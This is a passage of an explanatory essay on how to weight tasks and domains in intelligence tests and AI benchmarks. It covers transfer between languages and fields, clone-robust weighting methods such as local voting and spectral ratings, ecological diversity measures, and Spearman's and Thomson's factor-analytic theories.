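Logic problems about truth-tellers and liars improved performance in mathematics almost as much as mathematics problems did, but mathematics problems improved performance in logic only about an eighth as much as logic problems did. The first result suggests treating the two fields as one domain, while the second suggests keeping them separate. Averaging the two results would give an intermediate value that is accurate for neither direction.

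The figures are gains in percentage points, the measure *Donors and Recipients* (2025) uses for transfer between tasks and languages. These gains are only a rough guide to how much learning effort transfer saves, because they also depend on how much room a model has to improve.

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured the saving more directly. They trained models on equal amounts of text in two languages until the models predicted one of these, the target language, as well as a model trained on 42 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of that language alone. If the second language makes no difference, the mixture must contain 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language. If 63 billion are enough, the model needed only 31.5 billion tokens of the target language, so transfer saved a quarter of the 42 billion.

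Longpre and colleagues compared 38 languages in this way, measuring 80 pairs directly and estimating the rest. How much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much the other helped it, with a correlation of −0.11. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, whereas Chinese and Farsi did not. Transfer was better on average between languages with the same script. Some languages, such as Urdu and Pashto, mostly interfered with the others.

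Later learning can also undo earlier learning. The model in Yang and colleagues' experiments scored 38% in science after training on science alone. It scored 41% when it was trained on mathematics before science, but only 25% when it was trained on mathematics after science. Averaging the training required over both orders, as in the example with reading and writing, assumes that an agent keeps what it has learned. When it doesn't, the two orders produce agents with different skills, so the average combines the training required for different sets of skills.

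### Different learners and different starting points

Whether two fields are separate can depend on how a system learns. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that models trained on mathematics failed to generalize to code, and that models trained on code failed to generalize to mathematics. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a teacher model guided the learner's own attempts. Practice on code or science then generally improved mathematics as well, and changing the teacher's origin made more difference than changing the field. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) found that models trained to use feedback on mathematical problems also became better at using feedback on code. A designer could therefore count mathematics and code as separate domains or as closely related ones, depending on which learner the evidence came from.

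Transfer also depends on how a task is presented. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, trained a model on small Sudoku-like puzzles with extra rules, given either as a symbolic description or through two solved examples. On new combinations of familiar rules, the model solved 99% of puzzles with the description and 95% with the examples. On new rules whose parts had never appeared together in training, it did worse with the description than with no information about the rules, while the examples still helped. The puzzles were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the model received the rules.

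The learner's prior knowledge can change the result just as much. Suppose reading takes 100 hours to learn, and history and geography take another 30 hours each. Someone who can't read needs 130 hours to learn history, but then needs 30 hours for geography instead of 130, so transfer from history to geography is 77%. Someone who can already read needs 30 hours for each subject in either order, so transfer is zero. Yudkowsky allows for this by defining a distinct domain relative to background knowledge that the agent can use in every domain under comparison, but he doesn't say what the background should include.

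Prior knowledge may also explain why practice in every field seemed to help with mathematics in Yang and colleagues' experiments. They suspect that the model's earlier training included a lot of mathematics, so practice in any field could bring out ability it already had. If so, the large gain from logic doesn't mean that practice in logic teaches mathematics, and a model trained on less mathematics might have gained much less.

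If each agent's own learning determined the weights, agents would take differently weighted tests, and an agent that transferred no learning between tasks would count as having more separate domains. To compare agents fairly, a designer has to choose one reference learner and one starting point for all of them. A school could reasonably choose its own pupils at age eleven, but no choice is as natural for a test that compares people, bees and language models.

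## Turning distances between tasks into weights

A designer can estimate the distance between every two tasks by comparing their best policies or measuring transfer between them. Tasks closer than a cut-off can then be grouped into domains, but a small change in distance can cause a large change in the weights. Suppose the tasks are reading, spelling and chess, with chess far from the other two. If domains are weighted equally and the cut-off is 5, chess gets half of the weight when reading and spelling are 4.9 apart, but only a third when they are 5.1 apart.

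Several recent methods avoid this by calculating each task's weight directly from the distances, so that tasks share more weight the closer they are. The resulting score is partition invariant, like any score with additive task weights, but how much it changes when copies of a task are added depends on the method.

### Conditions on the weights

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, treat each task as a point in a space and look for a rule that gives weights to any finite list of points. They want the rule to meet five conditions:

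- Positivity: every task has a weight above zero.
- Symmetry: if tasks can trade places without changing the distances within the list, they have the same weight.
- Fairness among near-copies: two tasks that are very close together have nearly the same weight.
- Continuity: moving every task slightly, without adding or removing any, changes each weight only slightly.
- Locality: adding a near-copy of a task hardly changes the weights of tasks beyond a certain distance from it.

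Words like "nearly" and "hardly" have an exact meaning here. Fairness requires that for any difference in weight, however small, there is a distance below which the weights of two tasks never differ by more than that amount. This distance must not depend on where the other tasks are.

The list does not require a group of near-copies to have about the same total weight as the single task it replaced, though one might expect this as the natural extension of copy invariance. If agents score almost the same on every task in the group, only the group's total weight affects the overall score. Berriaud and Wattenhofer consider this condition but reject it because it conflicts with symmetry and fairness.

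### Why the conditions conflict

Their counterexample uses four points in three-dimensional space. Let one point be board games, and let the other three be language tasks (reading, letters and essays) that are very close together, at a distance of about 1 from board games. Suppose that letters and essays are much closer to each other than to reading. If groups must keep their weight, the weights follow in three steps:

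1. Letters and essays together weigh about as much as a single writing task in the same place.
2. Reading and this writing task are equally far from board games, so by symmetry they weigh the same.
3. Reading and writing together weigh about as much as a single language task. With only two tasks on the list, symmetry gives each of them 1/2.

Reading therefore gets a weight of about 1/4, while letters and essays get about 1/8 each. If the three language tasks instead sit at the corners of a tiny equilateral triangle, with board games directly above its centre, they have equal weights by symmetry. Together they have a weight of 1/2, so each gets about 1/6.

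The language tasks can be as close together as we like in both arrangements. Fairness then requires nearly equal weights, but in the first arrangement reading gets twice the weight of essays. Continuity fails too, because a tiny movement changes reading's weight from 1/4 to 1/6.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep fairness and continuity but give up the requirement that groups keep their weight. Suppose a list starts with board games at 1/2 and reading and writing at 1/4 each. If the designer splits writing into letters and essays, each of the three language tasks gets about 1/6. Writing's total share rises to about 1/3 at reading's expense, while board games keep their half. Locality protects the weights of distant tasks when a task is copied, but not those of its neighbours.

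This is a real drawback, since an agent that reads well and writes badly would lose points from the split. The benefit is protection against someone who adds a near-copy of a test to take weight away from the original. For example, a developer might write a reading test almost identical to the existing one, train its own model on the new questions, and then submit the test. Agents would then score differently on the two tests, so the division of weight between them would matter.

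### Splitting votes among nearby tasks

Berriaud and Wattenhofer's own method uses what they call local voting. The designer chooses a radius r. Every point of the space that is within r of at least one task has one vote, and splits it equally among all the tasks within r. A task's weight is its share of all the votes:

weight of t = (1/V) × integral of 1/n(z) over all points z within r of t

Here n(z) is the number of tasks within r of z, and V is the total volume of the points that vote. On a line, length replaces volume. A near-copy of a task is within r of almost the same points as the original, so it adds few new votes and mostly divides the existing ones.

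Suppose three tasks lie on a line at 0, 0.2 and 10, and r is 1. The task at 0 reaches the points from −1 to 1, and the task at 0.2 reaches those from −0.8 to 1.2. These two tasks split the votes from the overlap, which has length 1.8, and each also gets all the votes from a length of 0.2 that the other doesn't reach. Each therefore gets 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 votes. The task at 10 shares no points with the others, so it gets 2 votes. Dividing by the total of 4.2 gives weights of about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48, whereas equal weighting would give each task a third.

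If the two near-copies are reading and writing and the distant task is board games, agent A leads agent B by 0.59 to 0.50. This is almost the same result as when language was a single domain. As writing moves away from reading, the weights change gradually:

| Distance between reading and writing | Weight of each | Weight of board games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
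| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At a distance of 2, no stretch of the line is within reach of both tasks, so they count as completely separate. B overtakes A when the distance passes 1.33.

The radius determines how far apart two tasks must be to count as different. With the tasks back at 0, 0.2 and 10, a radius of 0.1 or less gives each task a weight of one third, and B wins at any radius below 0.15. A very large radius also makes the weights nearly equal, because almost every voting point then reaches all three tasks. With a radius of 100, the weights are all between 0.32 and 0.35, and B wins again. A designer could therefore determine the winner by adjusting the radius.

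Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that local voting meets all five conditions in Euclidean space, where distance is measured in a straight line. Locality applies to tasks at least 2r away from the copied one. They also prove that averaging the weights over a range of radii still meets the conditions. The result then depends less on any single radius, but the designer still has to decide how much each radius counts.

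Tasks less than 2r apart have less protection, even against exact copies. Suppose r = 1 and board games are 1 away from language on the line, so that each starts with half the weight. Two identical language tasks together get 56% of the weight, and eight get 63%, which is enough for B to win. The total for language can never exceed two thirds, because some points reach only board games. Local voting therefore limits the effect of copies but is not copy invariant.

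A method that uses only distances also ignores how much each task matters. In the first example, the task at 10 gets 48% of the weight, whether or not it is important, because no other task on the list resembles it. A designer could give more votes to regions where the tasks are important. Berriaud and Wattenhofer expect most of their conditions to still hold when votes are measured by something other than volume, but symmetry becomes hard to satisfy.

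### Computation and the choice of space

The exact weights are hard to calculate in spaces with many dimensions. The regions around n tasks can overlap in up to 2ⁿ combinations, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer think a fast exact method is unlikely. They suggest estimating the weights by drawing random points within r of each task, counting how many tasks lie within r of each point, and averaging the reciprocals of those counts. By their formula, about 4.4 million points per task are enough to estimate all the weights for 12 benchmarks to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. For the 57 subjects of MMLU, about 126 million per task are enough. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer points may be enough.

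The effect of the radius also depends on the number of dimensions. With r = 1, two tasks 0.2 apart on a line share 90% of the points they reach. In a space with 768 dimensions, a typical number for language models' representations of text, they share only about half a percent, so the method would treat them as almost entirely separate. A larger radius would restore the overlap, but a radius that works in one space can be useless in another.

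The proof doesn't extend to every kind of distance. Suppose each task is a point in the plane, and the distance between two tasks is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance. The tasks at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are then all 1 apart, so symmetry requires equal weights. With r = 1, local voting gives them about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.29. Berriaud and Wattenhofer use a similar example to show that local voting violates symmetry with this distance.

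Some sets of distances don't fit into any Euclidean space. Suppose school arithmetic is 1 away from addition, division and fractions, which are each 2 away from one another. Arithmetic would have to lie halfway between addition and division and halfway between addition and fractions, which is impossible because division and fractions are at different points. In Hernández-Orallo's measure, a card-sorting task can be at distance 0 from both the colour task and the shape task, although those two are 20 apart. Transfer causes a different problem because it can be much stronger in one direction than the other, while a distance has to be the same in both.

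Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave it to the designer to find a suitable distance. They would also like a rule that needs only the table of distances and no surrounding space, but they do not settle whether such a rule can meet their conditions.

### Dividing up the whole space

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) presents another way to weight near-copies, in the context of training language models on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a function that predicts which answers people prefer. Having many near-copies of one answer in the data can change the results of the standard method. The paper therefore weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data.

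One experiment tested this on descriptions of Paris, with a language model simulating people with different tastes. Under the standard method, adding near-copies changed the highest-rated topic from romance to art. With the region-based weights, the topics' average ratings stayed roughly the same.

The same weights could be used for tasks. In Procaccia and colleagues' worked example, the space is a square with sides of length 1 and items at three of its corners.

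| Item | Weight before | Weight after adding a near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The original and its near-copy together have a weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 that the original had alone. But the near-copy has almost all of this weight, because it lies between the original and most of the square. As the near-copy moves along the edge towards the corner, the original's weight falls towards zero. When the two coincide, they split the region evenly and the original's weight jumps to about 0.19.

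Berriaud and Wattenhofer criticize the method for this discontinuity and for giving very different weights to tasks that are close together. Under local voting, by contrast, every task on a list of n tasks has a weight of at least 1/n².

How serious the criticism is depends on the agents. Procaccia and colleagues assume that a person's ratings of two very similar answers are very similar. If the same holds for agents' scores on similar tasks, splitting weight unevenly between near-copies does little harm. But the developer who trained a model on a near-copy of the reading test could use this method to shift nearly all of the original test's weight to the copy.

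Region-based weights also depend on where the space ends. If the tasks at 0, 0.2 and 10 lie in a space that runs from 0 to 10, they get weights of 0.01, 0.50 and 0.49. If the space runs from −10 to 10, the weights are about 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The edges of a space of answers or tasks are seldom obvious, so the designer has a lot of freedom in choosing them.

### The effective number of domains

Ecologists face a similar problem when they measure diversity, since a pond doesn't become more diverse when a biologist reclassifies one species as two. In 2012 Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a family of measures that take the similarity between species into account. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, explain how these measures work. Let pᵢ be the share of species i in the community, and let Zᵢⱼ be the similarity between species i and j, from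 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. One member of the family is

D = 1 ÷ (sum of pᵢ × Zᵢⱼ × pⱼ over all pairs i, j, including each species paired with itself)

The sum is the average similarity between two individuals picked at random. D is an *effective number* of species, because it equals n for n equally common, completely dissimilar species.

In a test, domains correspond to species and weights to shares. Two unrelated domains with half of the weight each have an effective number of 2. If the designer relabels one of them as two identical domains with a quarter of the weight each, the effective number stays at 2. The effective number rises to 2.05 if the two parts have a similarity of 0.9, and to 2.67 if they have nothing in common. Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves that merging identical species never changes the diversity, and that merging nearly identical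 ones therefore changes it only slightly.

The effective number is one way to measure how many domains an agent has mastered, a question Yudkowsky's essay left open. To calculate it, the designer can convert distances into similarities with e^(−distance). A plain count gives 2 both for an agent that has mastered only reading and writing and for one that has mastered only reading and board games. With equal weights, the effective number is 1.10 for the first agent, whose domains are 0.2 apart, and 2.00 for the second, whose domains are 10 apart.

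The formula for D takes the weights as given, but the designer can also choose the weights that maximize D. D belongs to a family of measures that differ in how much importance they give to rare species, and Leinster and Meckes prove that some set of weights maximizes all of them at once. In their example of a pond with one species of newt and two similar species of frog, the newt gets 0.478 and each frog gets 0.261. For the tasks at 0, 0.2 and 10, the best weights are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48, the same to two decimal places as with local voting.

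With diversity-maximizing weights, exact copies of a task share the original's weight, provided that the best weights for the original list were unique, because merging identical tasks doesn't change the diversity. Berriaud and Wattenhofer gave up this property, but diversity-maximizing weights lose fairness among near-copies. In the counterexample, reading gets close to 1/4, while letters and essays get close to 1/8 each.

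Maximizing diversity can also give a task zero weight. Suppose the colour and shape tasks have nothing in common, and the card-sorting task that either rule solves has a similarity of 1 to both. The best weights are then 1/2 for colour, 1/2 for shape and 0 for the third task. This is sensible if anyone who can do the colour or shape task can also do the third. Leinster and Meckes defend such results with the example of a forest that has one species of oak and eleven species of pine, all equally common, where removing one pine species makes the forest more balanced.

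The method needs only a table of similarities, so it works for tasks that don't fit into a Euclidean space. But the table must be symmetric for the theorem about a single best set of weights to hold, so one-way transfer between tasks remains a problem.

The general method for finding the best weights checks every subset of the tasks. A computer can easily check the 4,096 subsets of 12 benchmarks, but 57 subjects have about 10¹⁷ subsets. Leinster and Meckes show that the problem is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that works in all cases. The best weights are much easier to find for some tables, including those derived from a tree of categories, for which no task gets zero weight.

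The designer also has to choose a scale. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) converts each distance to e^(−u × distance), where u works much like the radius in local voting. With u = 10, reading and writing together get 64% of the weight, and B beats A. With u = 0.1, the tasks at 0 and 0.2 get weights of 0.34 and 0.16, although they are near-copies.

### Spectral Ratings

Kaisers, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Ratings*, apply the idea of sharing weight to individual questions in a language benchmark. They use an *embedding*, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings should give arrows that point in similar directions. If vᵢ is the arrow for question i, with length 1, its weight is

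wᵢ = vᵢᵀ (VᵀV + γI)⁻¹ vᵢ ÷ d

where d is the number of dimensions, V is the table of all the arrows, and I is the identity matrix. VᵀV measures how crowded each direction is, so taking the inverse gives less weight to questions that resemble many others. The number γ, which the designer chooses, keeps the calculation stable in directions with few questions.

Suppose three questions point in perpendicular directions and γ = 0, so each has a weight of 1/3. If the designer adds a copy of the third question, the copy and the original get 1/6 each. Kaisers and colleagues use such a case to compare a generalist that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 with a specialist that scores 0, 0 and 1. The generalist leads by 0.57 to 0.33. In a plain average, adding one copy of the third question puts the specialist ahead by 0.50 to 0.45, while the spectral scores stay the same.

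A larger γ weakens this protection. With γ = 1, one copy raises the third direction's share of the total weight from 33% to 40%. Kaisers and colleagues prove that copying one question, even infinitely many times, changes a model's score by at most 1/d times the gap between the model's result on that question and the result expected from similar questions. With answers scored 0 or 1 and d = 768 dimensions, the change is at most 0.13 percentage points.

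The guarantee is much weaker when a designer copies a whole domain. If the designer copied all 1,534 professional law questions in MMLU and each copy could shift the score by up to 1/768, the combined limit would exceed the full scale from 0 to 1. The actual change would be smaller, but we can't tell from the theorem how much smaller.

The limit for near-copies depends on how much they vary. In a simulation with 100 original questions in 64 dimensions, Kaisers and colleagues added near-copies that favoured a specialist. The specialist overtook a generalist in the plain average after about 100 near-copies, but in the spectral score only after about 10,000. With enough near-copies, the small differences between them add up, and the spectral score counts those differences as new directions.

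Kaisers and colleagues then rated 76 language models on MMLU, using results from HELM, a public collection of model evaluations. They found 106 questions that appear twice, 78 of them in both clinical knowledge and college medicine. In total, 740 questions, or about 5% of the benchmark, duplicate or closely resemble another question.

The spectral correction changes the MMLU ranking little. Of the 2,850 pairs of models, the spectral average orders only 21 differently from the plain average over questions, and 36 differently from the plain average over subjects. The two plain averages order 55 pairs differently from each other, so the choice between questions and subjects affects the ranking more than the correction does. This is partly because MMLU has few near-copies, so the correction might matter more for a collection of overlapping benchmarks.

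The results also depend on whether distances in the embedding reflect which questions test the same skill. Kaisers and colleagues acknowledge that a poor embedding would distort the weights, and some of their near-copies show how this can happen. One question asks which of four countries emitted the most carbon dioxide in 2017, and another asks which emitted the most per person. The wording is almost identical, but a model may well answer one correctly and not the other. Other pairs contain different questions about the same long historical passage. Because the passage makes up most of the text, the embedding places the questions close together.

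An embedding can also place tasks far apart even though they require the same skill. For example, an addition problem written in digits may be far from the same problem told as a story about apples. A designer could then increase the weight of addition by rewriting the sums as stories about many different things.

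## Scoring the abilities that tasks share

Agents that solve a sum written in digits usually also solve the same sum told as a story, which can show that both versions require the same skill. Psychologists have used such patterns for more than a century to look for *abilities*, unobserved traits that several tasks draw on. If a few abilities produce the results on many tasks, a designer can score the abilities and ignore how the tasks are grouped. Splitting a reading test in three doesn't create two new abilities, so it shouldn't affect the score.

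The evidence for abilities comes from correlations. The *correlation* between two tests measures how closely agents' results on one follow their results on the other. It is 1 if the results rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they show no such tendency. Researchers use *factor analysis* to try to explain a table of correlations by a few unobserved quantities, called factors. The British psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the idea in 1904 and later defended it with an argument against averaging that is largely about how to count domains.

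### Spearman's objection to averages

In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), Spearman complained that intelligence testing had become a "hotchpot". Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon had put many unlike tests into one pool in 1905, and most testers took the result to be the average of a person's abilities. Spearman thought nobody could calculate such an average, because it would require a definite list of abilities, comparable in size, with none repeated or left out. Similarly, people calculating their average weekly spending can't mix weeks with months, count Christmas week several times or skip the weeks when the rent is due.

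Spearman's example was a scale by the American psychologist Robert Yerkes with 15 subtests. One person's average was 6.5 if motor ability, perception, memory and imagination counted as part of intelligence, and 2.9 if they did not. Yerkes listed analysis as the subject of one of the remaining subtests but said that it also occurred in three others. Leaving out those three, to count analysis only once, raised the average from 2.9 to 4.25. Memory and judgement had three subtests each while imagination had one, and Spearman asked why it should not be the other way round. He thought it was easy to put the subtests on a common numerical scale by dividing each by its spread, but that the problem of deciding how much each one should cover was insoluble.

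He also did not think psychologists could solve the problem by agreeing on a list, because the list would still be arbitrary. He imagined a "sports quotient" and asked whether cricket, tennis and billiards, which all depend mainly on the eye, should count as one ability or many.

### The general factor

Spearman's alternative was to divide each result into two parts:

result on test i = lᵢ × g + a part specific to test i

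Here g is the *general factor*, a quantity that varies from person to person and affects results on every test. The number lᵢ is the test's *loading*, its correlation with g when results are standardized. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with one another, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

One can check whether a single general factor could explain a table of correlations without knowing the loadings. In an example Spearman invented, finding opposites and completing sentences correlate at 0.80, while discrimination and cancellation correlate at 0.09. Correlations between a test in one pair and a test in the other are 0.30 or 0.24. The products 0.80 × 0.09 and 0.30 × 0.24 both equal 0.072, so their difference, which Spearman called a tetrad difference, is zero. He proved that when the tetrad differences are zero for every set of four tests, one general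 factor and unrelated specific parts can account for the whole table.

Spearman concluded that the choice of tests hardly matters. By his theorem of the "indifference of the indicator", any test measures g as well as any other with the same loading, even if it looks ridiculous. He also thought the hotchpot worked because the specific parts mostly cancel out in a large and varied pool of tests, leaving g.

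Suppose that all tests correlate at 0.3, so each has a loading of √0.3, or about 0.55. An average of three tests then correlates with g at 0.75, an average of ten at 0.90, and an average of thirty at 0.96. Two pools of thirty tests with no test in common would correlate at 0.93. A designer could therefore replace every test in a long battery and see little change in the ranking, without deciding what counts as a domain. But averaging cancels the specific parts of the tests only if those parts are unrelated, and the pieces of a split test share a specific part.

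### Copying one of three tests

In an equal-weight average of three tests that correlate at 0.3, each test has 1/3 of the weight. Adding a copy of the third test raises the total weight on that test to 1/2.

Many researchers would use the *first principal component* instead. This is the weighted sum of standardized results that varies most across agents, given that the squared weights sum to one. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, 2010) cites a survey in which 27 of 55 exploratory analyses of ability tests used this component as the general factor.

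Let each version of the third test have weight b, and each of the other two tests weight a. In a principal component, each test's weight is proportional to its correlation with the total, which gives two equations:

1.3a + 0.6b = λa

0.6a + 2b = λb

The largest λ that solves them is about 2.34, and b is then 1.74 times a. If we rescale the weights to sum to one, the two versions together get 63.5%, so the principal component inflates the copied test's weight more than a plain average does. This happens because a test that appears twice makes up more of the total and so correlates more strongly with it, and the method gives more weight to tests with stronger correlations. With ten versions of the third test, the group gets 94% of the weight, compared with 83% in a plain average.

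This can reverse the ranking of agents A and B. Suppose the first two tests are board games, on which A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.4, and the third is a language test, on which A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.6. Results on all three tests have the same spread. After the copying, A still leads by 0.60 to 0.50 on a plain average, but B leads by 0.53 to 0.52 when the tests are weighted by the principal component.

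The copy also makes the first component look more important, raising its share of the variance from 53% among the three tests to 59% among the four. Someone who took this percentage as evidence for a general ability would think the evidence had become stronger, although only a duplicate had been added.

### Weights from the inverse of the correlations

Another rule chooses the weights so that every test has the same correlation with the total. In matrix form, one multiplies the inverse of the table of correlations by a column of ones and rescales the result to sum to one. If c is the correlation between the two versions of the third test, the rule requires

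1.3a + 0.6b = 0.6a + (1 + c)b

so b = 0.7a ÷ (0.4 + c). As c approaches 1, b approaches half of a. The two versions then have 1/6 each, and their total is back to 1/3.

| Correlation between the two versions | Their share, equal weights | Their share, first component | Their share, inverse correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 56.2% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 61.8% | 35.0% |
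| Almost 1 | 50% | 63.5% | 33.3% |

This is because a copy imposes no new condition. The original weights already gave all three tests the same correlation with the total, and a copy of the third test has the same correlation as the third test itself. The old total therefore still satisfies the rule, and the two versions only have to divide a weight of 1/3 between them. With exact copies, any division works and the table of correlations has no inverse because two of its rows are identical, so the calculation uses near-copies and lets c approach 1. At c = 0.3, the two versions are no more alike than any other two tests, so they rightly count as two.

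The spectral weights for MMLU depend on the wording of questions, but this method depends on agents' results, so it would treat the sum and the story as near-copies. However, it favours luck, because it gives more weight to whatever correlates least with the rest. If a designer adds a coin toss to the three original tests, the coin toss gets 35% of the total, more than any real test, while the first component would give it no weight.

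Some weights can be negative. Suppose a general mathematics test correlates at 0.8 with both an algebra test and a geometry test, which correlate at 0.4 with each other. The weights that satisfy the rule are 1 for algebra, 1 for geometry and −1 for general mathematics. An agent that improved at general mathematics alone would then lose points. A measure of intelligence should not penalize improvement, so a designer would have to forbid negative weights and give up the equal correlations.

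Factor analysis can remove the coin from the score. The best linear estimate of g multiplies the inverse of the correlation matrix by the vector of the tests' loadings instead of a vector of ones. The three tests and the copy all have the same loading, so their weights don't change, while the coin drops out because its loading is zero.

But the analyst has to estimate the loadings, and the copy interferes with that. A one-factor model can reproduce a correlation of nearly 1 between the two versions only if both have loadings of nearly 1, and the supposed general factor is then little more than the third test. Tetrad differences show that a single factor fits poorly, since 0.3 × 1 is far from 0.3 × 0.3. The usual remedy is to add another factor for whatever the two versions share. The analyst therefore has to judge which tests belong together, though the correlations now provide evidence for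 this.

### Bloated specifics

Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's, called a factor of this kind a "bloated specific". It looks like a broad ability but exists only because someone wrote many nearly identical items about one narrow thing. *Self-pathology, the five-factor model, and bloated specific factors* gives an example from personality research. Most psychologists describe personality by five broad traits, but some analyses had found that problems with the sense of self formed a separate factor. The data came from 1,553 people in three studies, and one of the questionnaires had 15 scales about such problems. The paper illustrates that enough closely related scales can make a factor appear outside the broad traits.

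The usual way of building a test can make an overrepresented domain even more overrepresented. Spearman observed that designers tried out many tests and kept those that correlated best with the others. He compared this to sampling Americans, finding that most came from the East, and then throwing out the Westerners. If a pool starts with too many verbal tests, this procedure will tend to keep the verbal ones.

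Something similar happened in a 2009 study by Randy Floyd and colleagues, which Major set out to replicate. Floyd's team built batteries from a collection in which 43% of the tests concerned verbal knowledge or reading and writing. The verbal comprehension test had a higher average loading on the general factor than the other tests they examined. In many cases the loading was 1 or more, which would mean that the general factor and the verbal test were the same thing, unless the model was faulty.

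Major used a more varied collection. He drew tests at random to form batteries of two, four or eight, added eight further tests to each battery, and compared their loadings. A test's loading depended most on its own content and next on which other tests were in the battery. He concluded that the general factor from a small battery is too inaccurate for theoretical research, especially when the researcher uses principal components. In a 1987 study that Major reviews, Robert L. Thorndike added 17 tests one at a time to six batteries of eight. The tests' loadings in one battery typically correlated at 0.85 with their loadings in another, but the correlation was as low as 0.52 for some pairs of batteries.

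### Agreement between test batteries

If Spearman was right about the choice of tests, general factors from different batteries should be the same. Wendy Johnson and colleagues tested this in 2004 with 436 adults from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, who had all taken three batteries. The researchers fitted a model to each battery and estimated that the three general factors correlated with one another at 0.99 to 1.00.

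In *Still just 1 g*, Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard (2008) repeated the comparison with 500 Dutch seamen and five test batteries. The men were similar in age and somewhat less varied in ability than the general population. The batteries had many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal tests. The general factors from different batteries correlated at 0.95 or higher, except in comparisons involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, where the lowest correlation was 0.77.

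The exception, a test that bears Cattell's name, supports his warning. In all four of its tasks, people complete patterns of shapes by much the same method, so a factor extracted from them also includes whatever is peculiar to such patterns. Johnson and colleagues suspected that a good measure of g needs both words and figures. The small number of tasks may also have contributed to the exception, since the near-perfect correlations that Major reviews came from batteries with 11 or more tests.

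This is good evidence that a designer can choose among broad batteries without much effect on the general factor. The evidence for scores is weaker, because the correlations are between factors in a statistical model, which removes the parts specific to each test and the measurement errors. Actual totals include both. If the tests correlate at 0.3, two batteries of ten could have exactly the same general factor, but their plain averages would correlate at only 0.81. A school that admits the top tenth of applicants would then admit noticeably different pupils depending on the battery.

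### Many small elements

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist who disputed Spearman's theory for decades, showed that the same correlations can arise without a general factor. He supposed that the mind has a very large number of small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) sets out the mathematics and criticizes it. If two tests draw on fractions p₁ and p₂ of all bonds, their expected correlation is √(p₁ × p₂).

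Suppose there are 100 bonds and each test uses 30 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 9 bonds, which is 30% of the bonds each one uses, so they correlate at about 0.3. The tetrad differences are zero on average, as they would be if each test had a loading of √0.3 on a single general factor.

On Thomson's theory, it would make sense to weight bonds rather than tests. Three tests of 30 bonds each involve about 66 different bonds, because some bonds occur in more than one test. A copy of the third test uses the same 30 bonds, so it adds none. Splitting a test divides its bonds among the parts, perhaps with some shared. A score that counted each bond once would stay the same in either case, so it would have both copy invariance and partition invariance.

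However, nobody can observe a bond. Thomson left open whether bonds were inherited or learned, and he didn't insist that they were separate things. They might form a continuum, which one could divide into equally important parts, and then into smaller ones. But deciding which parts are equally important is the same as choosing a measure.

Tredoux argues that bonds are only general ability divided into parts, because Thomson assumes that any bond can help with any test. The fraction of bonds that a test uses is then just the square of its loading. Tredoux is right that the two theories predict the same average correlations. A table of correlations therefore can't show which theory is correct, and the results from the Dutch seamen can't either. If eleven tests each drew 30 of the 100 bonds at random, together they would cover about 98, so any two batteries of that size would measure almost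 the same thing.

Spearman's and Thomson's theories differ on whether a narrow test can be a good indicator of g. In Spearman's theory, even a ridiculous stunt is as good an indicator as any other test with the same g loading. In Thomson's theory, a test with a loading of 0.9 must sample 81% of the bonds, so a narrow test cannot be a good indicator. A designer who accepts Thomson's view would therefore want a broad battery even if a single test had a high loading.

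### Merging tasks in AI benchmarks

Factor analysis still depends partly on the choice of domains, because correlations depend on how broad the tests are. Spearman noted that broader classes of tasks usually have larger correlations. In one study, a test of finding opposites correlated with g at 0.71, while a test of comparing metronome speeds correlated at only 0.32. He thought the metronome correlation was low because no task could be more monotonous.

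Merging tasks into domains can greatly increase the share of variance that the first principal component accounts for. Suppose every pair of 100 tasks correlates at 0.3. The first component then accounts for about 31% of the variance. If a designer merges the tasks into ten domains of ten and uses the average for each domain, the averages correlate at 0.81, and the first component accounts for 83%. The tasks now seem to involve little more than one ability, although neither the tasks nor the agents have changed.

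Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found the same pattern in a large evaluation of AI agents. They tested 16 systems on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. The systems were eight language models, each run in two *harnesses*, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out actions. The first component accounted for 67.1% of the variance across the 54 benchmark scores, but only 32.0% across individual tasks. The task analysis covered 5,896 tasks, because it left out those on which every system got the same result.

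Shi and colleagues conclude that averaging the tasks in a benchmark hides independent ways in which systems differ. Some of the extra variety among tasks is probably luck, since each system attempted each task only three times and chance matters less in an average over a hundred tasks. A 1901 study of 325 students found no appreciable correlation among tests of 22 mental powers, and Spearman blamed the unreliability of the tests, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. So counting components among tasks probably overstates the number of abilities, and counting them among benchmarks may understate it.

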